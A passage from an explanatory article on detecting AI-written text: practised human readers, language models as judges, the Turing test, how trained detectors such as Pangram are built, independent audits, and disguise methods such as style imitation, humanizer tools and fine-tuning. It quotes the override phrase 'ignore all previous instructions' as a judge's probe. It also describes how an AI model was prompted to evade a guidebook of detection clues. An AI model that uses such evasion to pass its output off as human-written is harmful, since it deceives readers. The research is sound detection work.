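| Quotations | 22% | Every expert talks alike, and like the article itself |
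| Clarity | 20% | Explains too much or adds irrelevant detail |

Unpractised readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, while practised readers knew which ones chatbots overuse. Unpractised readers treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they flagged a lot of ordinary journalism. They also made the old mistake of expecting people to write more grammatically than machines.

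Each practised reader focused on something different. Only Reader 1 noticed the names of the people in the articles, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included a person named Emily or Sarah. Reader 4 looked at how an article flowed, and Reader 5 looked at whether the quotations sounded natural.

Relying on one kind of cue was risky. Reader 2, who depended heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in the same round. Three other readers who were new to Claude caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so experience with one chatbot often carries over to another. When practised readers mistook human writing for AI, the reason was often a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

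### When the text was disguised

In one round, the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased. The readers' majority vote was right about all 60 articles in that round, and the readers mentioned AI vocabulary more often than with the unparaphrased articles.

For the last round, the researchers paid each reader to list the clues they used, combined the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone following it. The readers' majority vote was still right every time. The model followed the advice to use fewer stock names, for example, and often named real people instead, but it gave them titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

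Individual readers' results were less reassuring. The readers gave their lowest confidence rating to 15% of their verdicts. Reader 1 still caught 27 of the 30 disguised articles but wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 human ones. Disguised AI text can therefore also harm honest writers, by making a careful reader too suspicious. Reader 3 missed all 30 disguised articles, and in the previous round had missed 25 of o1-pro's undisguised ones. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often.

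### Newer models and other readers

Russell and colleagues tested models from 2024 on American journalism. A smaller test from October 2026 suggests that an informed reader can still do well with scientific writing. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, half of them by Claude, without knowing how many were AI-written. The reader classified 108 correctly, but mistook six AI introductions for human ones and six human introductions for AI. That is good for a person working alone, but a false positive rate of 10% would be far too high to justify accusing anyone.

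Knowing a subject well does not seem to be enough to recognise AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people tried to detect it. In one, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German academic theses and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another, eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling real abstracts from AI-written ones.

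Ordinary readers are still guessing when they try to identify AI-generated text, as they were before ChatGPT. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news texts. They gave human and machine writing nearly the same average ratings, and none of the six models stood out, including those small enough to run on a home computer.

### Language models as judges

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, some teachers asked it whether it had written their students' work. According to *AI Has an Eye for AI*, by the blogger n8programs, a professor at Texas A&M gave several students zeros because ChatGPT said it had written their papers. A language model has no record of the texts it has written for other people, so it can only judge by style, as a reader would, and in 2023 ChatGPT did this very badly.

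Newer models are much better at detecting AI-generated text. n8programs gave a series of models 100 passages, half of them written by humans, and told them to answer in one word. The models had no special training in detection, and n8programs turned off reasoning where possible. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Three models from spring and summer 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, scored between 62% and 71%. By early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored above 90%.

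n8programs traced the improvement to greater exposure to chatbot text, a simpler explanation than greater intelligence. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85% when the prompt included four labelled examples of each kind of text. The model could already learn the difference, but it had probably seen very little chatbot text in training because there was little on the web before ChatGPT. Later models trained on a web that contained much more of it. Practised and unpractised human readers differ in a similar way.

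On a harder set of 1,526 passages that a model from Alibaba had misclassified twice, GPT-5.5 was right 86.8% of the time without examples and 96.2% with eight of each kind. Its best version still wrongly flagged 4.6% of the human passages, so n8programs advises against using language models as detectors and recommends Pangram instead. Pangram had paid for the experiment and supplied the passages, and its chief executive had suggested the idea. These ties are a reason for caution about the recommendation, but they don't explain why newer models scored so much higher than older ones on the same passages.

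Disguised text may be a bigger problem for these judges. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidebook based on their readers' clues and asked it to reason before answering. It caught nearly all the AI articles in the first four rounds, but only one of the 30 disguised ones. It also wrongly flagged about 11% of the human articles overall. Neither experiment tested a 2026 model on text written to evade that guidebook.

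### Why judges in a chat do worse

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 284 students and online workers. Each judge chatted with both at once for five minutes and then picked the human.

| Program | How often judges picked it as the human |
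|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% |

The basic instructions were for the model to convince the judge that it was human. The others also gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

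Most of the difference between this result and Russell and colleagues' apparently opposite finding comes from the task. Half of the chats had no more than eight messages, so the judges had far less text to go on than someone reading an article. The character also replaced the chatbot's usual style, which practised readers learn to recognise. Without the character, the judges picked the real person over GPT-4o in 79% of games.

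Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If its messages had been indistinguishable from a person's, they would have done so about half the time. They were responding to a real difference and misreading it, so a judge who always went against their own instinct would have been right 73% of the time. Many judges cited typos or a "human" way of talking, which a model can easily fake. They also spent much of their time on small talk. Judges did best when they said something strange to see the reaction, or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but someone reading a finished article can't do either.

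People who often talked to chatbots were not consistently better judges, a result that seems to conflict with the claim that practice helps. But people who often use chatbots don't necessarily use them for writing. Russell and colleagues' unpractised group included people who used language models for tasks other than writing, and they did no better than chance. Even a professional editor of chatbot prose might have little advantage in judging a few lines of slang.

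### Mistakes that nobody corrects

People who say they can always spot AI writing may be counting only their successes. Suppose someone reads 100 AI-written posts in a month, recognises the 30 clumsiest and takes the other 70 for human. Because they know only about the 30 they caught, they will feel as if they catch every AI post, although they catch only 30%. False accusations are hard to learn from too, because an accuser can dismiss a truthful denial as a lie.

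Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy for the same reason. In the first round of Russell and colleagues' experiment, the unpractised readers were nearly as confident as the practised ones, with average ratings of 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to estimate their own accuracy. Students who thought they had done well tended to have done so, but the online workers' estimates were unrelated to their actual accuracy.

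Outside an experiment, there is often no way to check whether a reader who suspects AI is right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which the reviewer accuses a book of being machine-written. Many of the books are about AI, so some reviewers may well be practised readers of AI text. But the accusations could come from real recognition, mistaken suspicion or both, and the study leaves the question open.

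The objection is a good reason to distrust readers' own accounts of their skill, but it doesn't undermine the results of blind tests, in which the researchers know who wrote each text. It also doesn't explain how people become practised readers. They probably learn by editing chatbot text for a living, because they know where that text came from and so see thousands of correctly labelled examples. But they don't find out which other texts fooled them. Nobody pointed out Reader 3's mistakes when o1-pro's more casual style was introduced in the fourth round, and this reader relied on the same signs of informality again in the fifth.

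## How trained detectors work and how accurate they are

Practised readers rarely find out which texts fooled them. The developers of a trained detector know who wrote each text in their collection, so they can find the detector's mistakes and train it on them. Pangram, which did best in several of the tests above, relies heavily on this method.

### How developers train a detector

Pangram Labs, the company behind the detector, published its method in 2024. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe four steps:

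1. Collect human texts from before chatbots. The company gathered about 28 million from 2021 or earlier and set 4 million aside for testing. More than half were reviews. Only 23,000 were student essays and 16,000 were emails.
2. Take a sample of these texts and have language models write a counterpart to each, on the same topic and of about the same length.
3. Train a neural network to tell the human texts from the AI ones. The network is a transformer, the design that language models also use, but its output is a score for the whole text instead of a next token.
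4. Run the network on the remaining human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags. Generate an AI counterpart for each, add both to the training set and train again. Repeat until the network stops improving.

To match an 80-word, two-star restaurant review, the developers ask a model for a two-star review of the same restaurant in about 80 words. For a student essay, a model first suggests a title for the essay and then writes its own essay under that title. Some requests also include the opening sentences of the human text for the model to continue, which makes the model's style closer to the original and the two texts harder to tell apart.

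Without this matching, the network could learn to separate the texts by topic or length. If the human texts were mostly short restaurant reviews and the AI texts mostly long essays about technology, a network that flagged every long text about technology would score almost perfectly on that collection, but it would also flag long technology essays written by people. When both texts in a pair share a topic and a length, the network has to rely on how they are written. The developers also delete openings such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because the network would quickly learn to rely on them and a user can easily cut them.

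The fourth step is necessary because the network finds most texts too easy to learn much from them. If it gives the correct label a probability p, the usual training penalty is −log p. A text it gets right with 99% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, while one it gets wrong with 99% confidence adds 4.6, as much as about 460 of the easy ones. Emi and Spero found that performance levelled off at around 40,000 texts of each kind, and that accuracy stayed below about 98% even with 100,000.

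The hard cases were in the rest of the collection. The first network wrongly flagged 1.8% of reviews, which would be about 270,000 mistakes in 15 million reviews. The company added as many as 10,000 mistakes of each kind to the training set. By its own measurements, this cut the average false positive rate on the reserved texts from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles, the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%.

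Each of these wrongly flagged texts also needs an AI-written counterpart. If the network had wrongly flagged many legal notices and the developers added only those to the training data, it might learn that every legal notice is human-written. Pairing each human notice with an AI-written one forces the network to learn how the two differ.

### How this differs from measuring perplexity

A trained detector learns from example texts which properties to use. A perplexity test measures only the predictability of the wording, a property its designers chose in advance. Examples can help them set the test's threshold but can't change what it measures.

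This is why training can help with dry human prose, such as the lab report that looked more predictable than a chatbot's sentence. If a network wrongly flags the lab report as AI-written, the developers add it to the training set along with an AI-written report that is about as predictable. The network can't tell these two apart by predictability, so it has to use other evidence, such as which stock phrases appear and how often. Unlike DetectGPT, a trained detector also doesn't need the probabilities of the model that wrote the text.

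A classifier can learn to label a famous document such as the Declaration of Independence as human-written, although perplexity tests misclassify it. But the classifier might do so by memorizing the document, in which case its developers would learn nothing about how it classifies texts outside its training data.

A trained detector may also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of writing, as OpenAI's withdrawn classifier did. Emi and Spero tested this by leaving all email out of the training set and then running the network on emails from Enron, the energy company whose messages became public after its collapse. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, many times its average rate on familiar kinds of text. After they trained it on most of the Enron emails, it made no errors on the 1,000 they had held back.

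### The Chicago audit

Independent tests matter because detector companies choose the texts for their own tests. Jabarian and Imas published a large audit in 2025. They used 1,992 human passages from public datasets, all dating from before 2020. For each passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write one on the same topic and of similar length. Newer models have since replaced all four.

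They ran every passage through the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free classifier, RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained to recognise text from GPT-2. Each range in the table runs from the best result to the worst across the four models, and in the last column across six kinds of text as well.

| Detector | Human passages flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI passages missed, threshold 0.5 | AI passages missed with false positives capped at 0.5% | AI passages missed after rewriting by a humanizer |
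|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% | 0–5% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 26–77% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 0.8–23% | 2–21% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | 15–95% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages at a threshold of 0.5 only because it flagged nearly every passage as AI. This is a good reason not to judge all detectors by a free one like RoBERTa.

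The fourth column applies the cap on false positives that Jabarian and Imas propose. The cap is 0.5% (0.005), which allows about ten wrongly flagged passages among the 1,992. Pangram had wrongly flagged none at the usual threshold, so the researchers could lower it until Pangram wrongly flagged about ten. Pangram then missed even fewer AI passages.

GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it gave them its highest score. It could stay under the cap on false positives only by flagging nothing, so it missed every AI passage. With the cap at 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages. A small change in the false positive rate an institution tolerates can therefore make the same product useless or quite good.

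The detectors made more mistakes on shorter texts. For the next table, the researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and kind of text.

| Kind of text | Human passages | Average words | Pangram: human flagged | Pangram: AI missed | GPTZero: human flagged | GPTZero: AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 0–2% | 1.0% | 2–7% |
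| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0–1% | 0.5% | 0–4.5% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0–3.2% |

About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words. Pangram's false positive rate on these was highest for restaurant reviews, at 2.5%. It missed few of the matching AI passages overall, but it missed 22% of the news items by Claude Opus 4, apparently two out of nine. GPTZero missed 44% of the same items. The researchers left Originality.ai out of this comparison because it returned no score for some of the very short passages.

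For the humanizer test, the researchers put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to get past detectors. GPTZero missed more than half of the rewritten passages in most categories, while Pangram missed at most 5% in any category and none of the novels or résumés. The rewriting also damaged the text. In one published example, a report on a failed North Dakota bill came back with an unexplained witness and a "recent court loss" that the original had not mentioned. A tool that did less damage might also be harder to detect, and results from one tool are weak evidence about others.

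The audit was in some ways an easier test than it looks. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, which are easy to tell from a 2025 chatbot's fiction. Some are so old-fashioned that a whole passage has no full stop. But Pangram also flagged none of the other 992 human passages at a threshold of 0.5, so its false positive rate on text of that kind is probably below about 0.3%. Some of the AI text was easy to identify as well. One printed example of a short passage by Claude Sonnet 4 is a refusal to write jokes that might hurt people.

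The researchers set the thresholds in the second table using the same texts they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is. A user who has to set the threshold in advance will probably get somewhat worse results. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their figures to last, and recommended regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

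### The company's own figures

Pangram's advertised error rates are much lower than an audit of this size could confirm. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's results for the version it released in July 2026: a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%. An outside tester would need about 73,000 human texts, with none falsely flagged, to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than advertised.

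The same report gives an AUROC of 0.9916, but with those error rates it should be at least 0.9965. At one threshold the detector catches 99.66% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, and lowering the threshold cannot reduce the share it catches. The company must have calculated the AUROC on different texts, or from a different score than the one it uses for its verdicts.

The headline rates also apply only to long English prose in complete sentences, according to Kharisma (2026) in *Pangram 4 review*, an article on another software company's blog. In Pangram's own tests, the detector missed 5.3% of AI text in Urdu and 3.2% in Persian. Pangram does not recommend the detector for texts under 50 words, computer code, technical manuals or writing that follows a template.

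A company's measurements of its competitors deserve even more caution. In Emi and Spero's 2024 comparison, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.2% of human texts, but Jabarian and Imas later measured 0.1%. Pangram Labs' *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a 2.01% false positive rate for GPTZero, double the 1% that GPTZero claims, while the Chicago audit found 0.7%. These gaps don't show that Pangram rigged anything, since the products may have improved between tests and the texts were different. But a buyer can't rely on one vendor's figures for another's product.

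Pangram Labs advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" and "3rd-Party Verified" on its home page, *AI Detector*, citing researchers at the Universities of Maryland and Chicago. Those researchers tested versions of Pangram from 2025 or earlier on text from models that are now obsolete. Jenna Russell, first author of the Maryland study of practised readers, also co-wrote the company's 2026 report.

### Tests on newer models

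Chatbots change several times a year, and a detector trained on old ones may miss new ones. In 2024 Emi and Spero reported that Pangram caught more than 99.6% of text from seven open models that it had not been trained on. But in May 2026 Pangram Labs acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had sometimes passed as human in the preceding weeks. The company retrained the detector and released it as Pangram 3.3. According to the model card (Pangram Labs, 2026), the new version was better at catching Claude 4.7 and models from GPT-5.4 onwards.

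Epoch AI ran its test a month later, so Pangram's perfect result on plainly prompted text came from a recently updated detector. Pangram might have done less well in April. The 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test came from only 99 authors, so the lack of false positives is weaker evidence than it would be if each passage had a different author.

The hardest independent test of Pangram 4 so far used scientific writing. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed one passage at a time, either ordinary prose or a mathematical proof, from research papers from 2019 to 2021. They gave a language model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because each model had the author's own writing to imitate, its text was much harder to detect than text from a plain request would have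 been.

The researchers then extracted the text from PDF files, as someone checking a published paper would have to, and compared several detectors. In the next table, each detector's threshold is set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, except where Pangram's own labels are used.

| Detector | AI prose caught | AI proofs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Simple classifier that counts words | 25% | 24% |
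| Pangram 4, its own labels | 69% | 32% |
| Pangram 4, adjusted threshold | 87% | 66% |
| Neural classifier trained on such papers | 92% | 88% |
| SnapJudge, which reads an image of the page | 93% | 92% |

Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's probabilities, failed almost completely on the text that trained classifiers mostly caught. The neural classifier did much better than the simple one, which shows that much of the evidence lies beyond individual word counts.

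Pangram did poorly with its own labels partly because its threshold is set to avoid flagging human text. It wrongly flagged one of the 3,000 human passages, and when the threshold was loosened to allow three such errors, it caught twice as many proofs. The rest of the gap comes mainly from unfamiliar text. The company had left mathematics out of its own evaluation, and PDF extraction scrambles formulas. When the researchers gave Pangram the original typesetting code and adjusted the threshold, it caught 88% of the proofs.

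Huang and colleagues checked whether their detectors were just flagging bad mathematics. They had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether a sample of the proofs were correct. The detectors caught correct AI proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, and they did not flag human proofs that contained errors. The AI proofs evidently had a recognisable style.

To measure how well detection works on a new chatbot, they also trained a smaller version of SnapJudge on fourteen of their fifteen models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for four models. Its catch rate fell from 88% to 81% on proofs and from 85% to 81% on prose. A new model is therefore somewhat harder to detect until the developers retrain, but most of what the detector learned from other models still applies.

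### Bender's objections

The computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) wrote *Pangram is not an oracle* in October, after a public accusation that AI had written a prize-winning short story. The post criticises how Pangram and its users talk about accuracy. Most of it is about how researchers should test a detector, but Bender's larger concern is that publishers can use such software to make racism against Black authors look objective.

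Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it depends on the mix of texts as well as on the detector. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts and misses 20% of AI texts is 89.5% accurate when half of the test texts are AI-written, and 98.8% accurate when only one in a hundred is. In the second case, a program that labels every text human would be more accurate, at 99%, even though it detects no AI text.

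Pangram's advertising illustrates the problem. eesel AI's *Pangram 4* found several accuracy figures on the company's website, including 99.98%, 99.9%+ and "over 99%". The error rates in Pangram's technical report would give an accuracy of 99.83% on an equal mix of human and AI texts, and 99.98% if about 5% of the texts were AI-written. Bender is right that a buyer learns little from such a number. But the technical report and the independent tests give both error rates, so a buyer can use those instead.

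Bender also objects that Pangram's case studies each measure only one kind of error. In one, Pangram 4 labelled 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash as AI-written, but the study included no human texts, so it couldn't measure how often the detector made false accusations. Another reports that the detector flagged none of 25,996 essays by school students in a public collection called PERSUADE, but it included no AI essays. As Bender points out, a program can avoid either kind of error entirely by giving every text the same label.

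Both case studies used Pangram 4, and no such trick could produce both results. But they covered different kinds of writing, so the detector could still miss many AI-written school essays. Tests that measured both false positives and missed AI text on matching texts provide better evidence. The Chicago audit did this for an older version and found both error rates very low. Huang and colleagues did it for Pangram 4 and found that it rarely flagged human scientific writing but missed two-thirds of AI-written proofs, which a case study of false positives alone would not have shown.

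A third case study has no error rates. Its headline claim is that AI is writing prize-winning fiction. Bender objects that the only support for this claim is Pangram's own scores for the stories. The objection holds, because nobody can tell whether those scores are right without independent knowledge of who wrote the stories.

Bender's most serious objection is to the perfect result on student essays. Bender writes that "perfect results usually point to something wrong with the evaluation setup", such as test texts that were also in the training data. A detector that had memorized an essay's label would classify that essay correctly even if it couldn't classify new ones.

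An accurate detector could make zero errors on a collection of 25,996 essays. If its true false positive rate were the 0.0041% that the company reports, it would falsely flag about one essay on average, and none about a third of the time. But the same kind of contamination could have lowered the company's figure.

The Enron experiment suggests that a detector may get a perfect score because it has trained on texts very similar to the test texts, even if it has never seen the test texts themselves. Pangram made no errors on 1,000 emails outside its training set, but only after it had trained on others from the same company. At its earlier error rate, it would have flagged about eight. Its results on an unfamiliar source could therefore be worse. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version in *Pangram 3.1*. They report tests on familiar and wholly new sources separately, and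 warn that developers can easily train on public benchmarks. Emi and Spero's 2024 benchmark included PERSUADE essays, so the company already had at least some of the collection, but that doesn't establish whether Pangram 4 trained on them.

Contamination of this kind casts doubt only on the low false positive rates. It can't explain the high catch rates, because the Chicago, Epoch AI and SnapJudge researchers all generated new AI text for their tests, which no detector could have memorised. The independent tests of false positives have much the same weakness as the company's. The Chicago audit took its human passages from public datasets, including Amazon and Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg books, and Emi and Spero used the same sources. Huang and colleagues say the risk affects every trained detector. Nobody can be sure that a text posted online since 2022 is human, so developers and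 testers both use older text.

Two checks by users have the same problem, because the texts they used had been online for years and a developer could have collected them. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), by the organiser of a romance readers' community, reports that Pangram found no AI in a large number of web stories from before ChatGPT. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes the blogger Cremieux's test of whether Pangram is biased against African writers. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024. That is encouraging, although a sample of 150 can't rule out a false positive rate of 2%.

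Pangram has also tested its detector for bias against people writing in a second language, which the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues had found in other detectors. Emi and Spero kept that study's 91 English-exam essays out of the training set, and the detector flagged none of them. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. The last result is less open to Bender's suspicion because it isn't perfect, but all three results come from the company itself.

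At least one contradictory result involves more recent writing. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer describes putting a year-old post through the detector. Pangram labelled one section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written and the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, both with high confidence. One of those verdicts must be wrong, whoever wrote the section. When deBoer split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled them human too. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a verdict can depend on how much of a text someone pastes in.

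Answering Bender directly would require testing detectors on human writing that no developer could have collected, such as essays that students write by hand under supervision after the detector's release. None of the tests above used such writing. Checking the company's figure of 0.0041% this way would take about 73,000 essays, which is hardly practical. Checking the 0.5% cap that Jabarian and Imas suggest would take only about 600 if the detector flagged none of them, and a single large school could supply those in a day.

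## Disguised text

People can disguise machine-written text as human writing by asking the model to imitate a particular writer, running the output through a rewriting tool, or using a model trained on one author's books. In published tests of these methods, the share of disguised text that detectors missed ranged from almost none to nearly all.

### Imitating a writer on request

Epoch AI's June 2026 test isolates the effect of imitation well, because the same models wrote both the imitations and the plain pieces, on the same topics. For the human texts, a coding agent chose 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and copied five passages of about 500 words by each from archived sources. All 495 passages date from before 2022, so a chatbot is very unlikely to have written any of them.

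To produce the AI texts, the researchers showed a model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. They then gave the same model a short request for a piece on that subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, each did this for every author, producing 297 imitations and 297 plain pieces in total. The researchers also removed titles and headings so that the detectors had to judge the prose.

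| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain AI pieces missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| All imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations of fiction writers missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of bloggers missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientists missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

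Imitation made a much larger difference to detection in science than in fiction, where it had little effect. Scientific papers follow conventions that leave less room for a writer's personal habits, so a model given five examples may copy more of what matters for detection, though Epoch AI did not test this explanation. Pangram 4's weak results in Huang and colleagues' test on research papers fit this pattern.

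These miss rates count imitations that Pangram or GPTZero labelled "Mixed" as misses. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. The lower rates apply to a teacher who follows up every "Mixed" verdict. Neither detector labelled any human passage "Mixed", so the choice does not affect the results for those passages.

The hardest model to detect varied by detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but only 5% each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's, while Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5, missing 27%. Splitting the results by both model and kind of writing leaves only 33 texts in each group, too few for precise figures. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, so its true miss rate there could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Even when a detector missed none of a group, its true miss rate could be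 as high as about 9%. The gap between science and fiction is much more reliable, because it is large and appears with all three detectors.

### Paraphrasing tools and humanizers

Some of the strongest experimental support for the 2023 forecast came from paraphrasing. Sadasivan and colleagues found that it took one type of detector from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and it also weakened watermarks. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), some of the same researchers reported that rewriting could still cut detection rates drastically, usually with little or no loss of quality.

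Companies now sell rewriting tools called *humanizers*. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a Pangram Labs study of 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, found that many existing detectors failed on the tools' output. Pangram reported that its own detector caught 73% of humanized text, and 94% after the company added such text to the training data. It also reported that GPTZero caught 35%, but a company's test of a competitor is weak evidence. Masrour and colleagues also trained a model specifically to evade the improved detector, and reported that the detector withstood it.

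Independent results vary a lot. In the Chicago audit, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 5% of any kind of text rewritten by one humanizer, while GPTZero missed about half. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a University of Notre Dame study, reported that both detectors failed almost completely against a different humanizer. The researchers started with the abstracts of 642 published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract twice and wrote a new one based on the article. The researchers then put all three versions through the humanizer.

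| Abstracts published | Detector | AI versions missed before humanizing | AI versions missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Pangram 3.2 | 19% | 98.5% |
| 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 44% | 96% |
| 2023–2025 | Pangram 3.2 | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 38% | 96% |

The miss rates before humanizing are high mainly because two of the three versions were rewrites of human text. Pangram missed only about 3% of the newly written abstracts, and GPTZero about 15%. Humanizing hid the newly written abstracts too, and on the 2023–2025 papers Pangram's average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every kind of text.

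Karr and colleagues tested published abstracts, not student essays, and used only one humanizer on one setting. They also did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense, so a tool that turned a chemistry abstract into nonsense would count as a success.

Pangram Labs has responded to humanizers by repeatedly retraining its detector. Pangram 3.3 had already replaced the version tested in the Notre Dame study by the time the study appeared in August 2026, and the company lists better detection of humanized text among the changes. Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers, according to the company's figures in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. That figure doesn't establish how Pangram 4 would do on the Notre Dame abstracts, which would require running it on the same humanized files.

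Some later evidence comes from a public leaderboard that each month runs 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business emails and news articles, through commercial humanizers and has seven commercial detectors score the results. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed the October 2026 round, which covered 11 tools. The detectors' average probability that a tool's output was human-written ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. The lowest score went to the product that had fooled Pangram and GPTZero at Notre Dame. The texts were different, and the settings and versions may have been too, so this doesn't prove that detectors had caught up with it. But it does show that a tool's success in one test is a poor predictor of its success in another. The score of 0.96 also means that at least one tool was still getting past most of the commercial detectors that autumn.

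### What humanizers do to the facts

Humanizers can also introduce errors into a text. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to check whether numbers, names and phrases in quotation marks survived the rewriting. Of the 33 texts, 20 contained at least one of these. Every tool changed or dropped at least one in at least 35% of those 20 texts, and the worst did so in 65%.

Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and some of those were harmless. For example, one source was a blog post with sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, and rewording such a line doesn't make it false. The tools altered numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of the texts that had any. The program also missed some errors. One humanizer changed advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" to "take it easy the day before", and the program didn't flag it because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

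Humanizers that evaded detectors more successfully tended to alter more facts, as would be expected if evasion required heavier rewriting. But with only 11 tools, this pattern could easily have been chance. The tool that evaded detectors least still altered facts in 55% of the texts.

Rewriting can also leave its own traces. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used 92 passages published by US government agencies and versions that chatbots had rewritten in a stereotypical AI style. They ran the AI versions through a freely available humanizer, then compared how well several detectors separated the AI text from the human originals.

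| Detector | AUROC before humanizing | AUROC after humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a general-purpose model asked who wrote the text | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars, which also relies on predictability | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The same humanizer made the text harder to detect with two detectors and easier with the other two. None of the four would be reliable enough to support an accusation. Even Jev, the best of them, misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI at a threshold of 0.5. The experiment did not include a commercial detector.

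### A model trained on one author's books

Training a model on an author's work can change the model's style far more than showing it a few examples. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) bought the complete works of 30 living authors and *fine-tuned* a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, which means they continued its training on that author's books alone. Each copy then wrote one excerpt of up to 450 words.

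For comparison, ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 award-winning authors from a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes worked from the same instructions. At a detection threshold of 0.9, Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary models' imitations but only 3% of the fine-tuned models', while GPTZero flagged 91% and 0% respectively. Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts.

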